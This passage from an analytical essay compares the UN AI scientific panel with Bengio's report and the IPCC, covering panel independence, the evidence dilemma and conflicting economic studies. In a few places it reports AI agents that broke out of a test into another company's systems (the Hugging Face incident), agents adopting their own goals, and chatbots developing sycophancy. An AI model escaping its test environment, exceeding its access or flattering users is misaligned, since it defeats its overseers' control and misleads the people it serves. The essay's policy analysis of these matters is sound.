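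In 2025, Rishi Bommasani, one of the writers on Bengio's team, proposed seeking consensus through NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference. He argued that existing bodies gather evidence but that none is responsible for finding out what researchers agree on. A conference could poll thousands of them, but it would have no formal tie to governments, and many attendees work for the companies whose products they would be judging.

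### Criticism of the UN panel

The UN panel defines AI systems as "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that this definition leaves out the people who design and train the systems. He traces the wording through earlier OECD and European Union definitions and finds that developers gradually became less visible. He worries that governments will copy the omission into their policies.

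The panel's text partly supports Salvaggio. Its members write that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", or exaggerated flattery, to prolong conversations, which leaves out the companies that trained them. But they also write that private firms make decisions about training data, safeguards and release internally, and that design and deployment decisions are the main causes of harm. Salvaggio quotes the point about causes of harm and thinks the definition undermines it. The panel could fix the definition without changing its evidence.

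In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) make a similar complaint about the September brief. They argue that the panel treated the Hugging Face breach mainly as a failure of alignment, when it was a failure of corporate oversight that existing liability law could address. They also question why the panel chose this incident and criticise how little outsiders can see of how the panel works.

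The UN panel partly anticipates this in its announcement. It says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity was neglected, and recommends incident reporting and independent scrutiny like those used in aviation and medicine. It then describes agents that adopt their own goals as the graver concern. Both sides could be right, since the agents needed a goal and a security weakness to exploit. Researchers could learn more by putting other AI models in the same environment. If only some broke in, differences between the models, probably in their training, would explain part of the result. If all of them broke in, the test could not distinguish poor security from a fault common to current training methods.

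Governments from rich and poor countries agreed that the UN panel should be independent of large technology companies, but the Council on Foreign Relations counts four members, a tenth of the total, whose main jobs are at such companies in the United States. The UN does not review or approve the members' findings. The panel says that members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. This promise rules out taking orders from an employer, but a member could still favour an employer without being told to.

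Excluding everyone from industry would also have a drawback, because companies hold much of the best evidence about their own AI models. Bengio's team took comments from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft but kept the final say over the text. Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries collect confidential data from companies and publish it in a form that does not expose trade secrets.

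### Can researchers agree in time?

The IPCC published its first report 94 years after Arrhenius estimated the warming from doubled CO2. If agreement about AI took even a tenth as long, the AI systems being assessed would be obsolete. But hardly anyone worked on the climate problem for about half that time, and once the White House asked, Charney's group needed only five days to reach agreement.

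Governments also asked for an assessment before they had proof. The IPCC's first report came out before anyone could detect human influence on the climate, but it was still useful because it set out what physics already implied and what nobody could yet observe.

The argument for waiting is that an early assessment can make guesses look official. When the UN panel's preliminary report came out, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said in a United Nations press release that its findings were "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". But the panel had spent about three months summarising other people's research and had not replicated any of it. A government that acts on such a report may also adopt a rule that does not work and then find it hard to remove.

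Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma: acting early risks entrenching bad measures, and waiting leaves people exposed. A calculation with invented numbers shows what governments would need from a panel. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion. If a certain danger is real, it will do $20 billion of damage, half of it before conclusive evidence arrives. The safeguard would prevent all damage from the day it starts. If p is the probability that the danger is real, then

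cost of acting now = 1

cost of waiting = p × (10 + 1) = 11p

in billions of dollars. Acting now is cheaper if p is above 1/11, or about 9%. If the safeguard prevents only half the damage, the threshold rises to about 17%.

In this example a government should act on a danger that is probably not real. It needs a panel only to estimate whether the probability is nearer 3% or 30%, not to prove that the danger is real. The IPCC's term "unlikely" would be too broad, because it covers 0 to 33%. The numbers for AI are much harder to estimate, as the earlier discussion of risk models showed, but waiting for certainty also assumes that little damage will happen in the meantime.

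The delay is mostly in the research itself, since a good study of an AI model often appears after the developer has replaced the model. Writing reports faster would not help much, because Bengio's team used evidence published before December 2025 and had its report out by February.

### When the studies are few and do not match

A panel can settle some questions with a single case. The Hugging Face incident shows that AI agents can break out of a test and into another company's systems, but not how often this happens. One breach in a thousand similar tests would be alarming, and one in ten million much less so, but only the developers know how many tests ended normally.

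To estimate how large or common an effect is, a panel needs studies that measure the same thing, and the UN panel had trouble when it lacked them. It reports that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI fell by about 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. It calls this evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be true, but the American figure covers only one age group, while the Danish result, as the panel describes it, is not limited in this way. Bengio and colleagues summarise the early evidence as no effect on overall employment, with signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some exposed occupations. Both results fit that summary even if AI has the same effect in Denmark and the United States.

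Forecasts of economic growth are even harder to compare. The panel gives one estimate that AI will raise productivity by under 1% in total over ten years, another that it will raise national output by 5 to 7% over the same period, and a third, from a survey of experts, that it will add about 1.2% a year to productivity by 2030. These cannot be meaningfully averaged, because the second measures output instead of productivity and the third is an annual rate instead of a ten-year total.

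The panel's treatment of the survey is more useful. The experts disagreed much more about what a given advance in AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI would advance. Most of the spread in their forecasts remained even when they all assumed the same rate of progress. This identifies the source of the disagreement without resolving it, as Cess's comparison did when it traced differences between climate models to clouds. An AI panel can do the same with existing studies if its members check whether two results answer the same question before they explain why the results differ.
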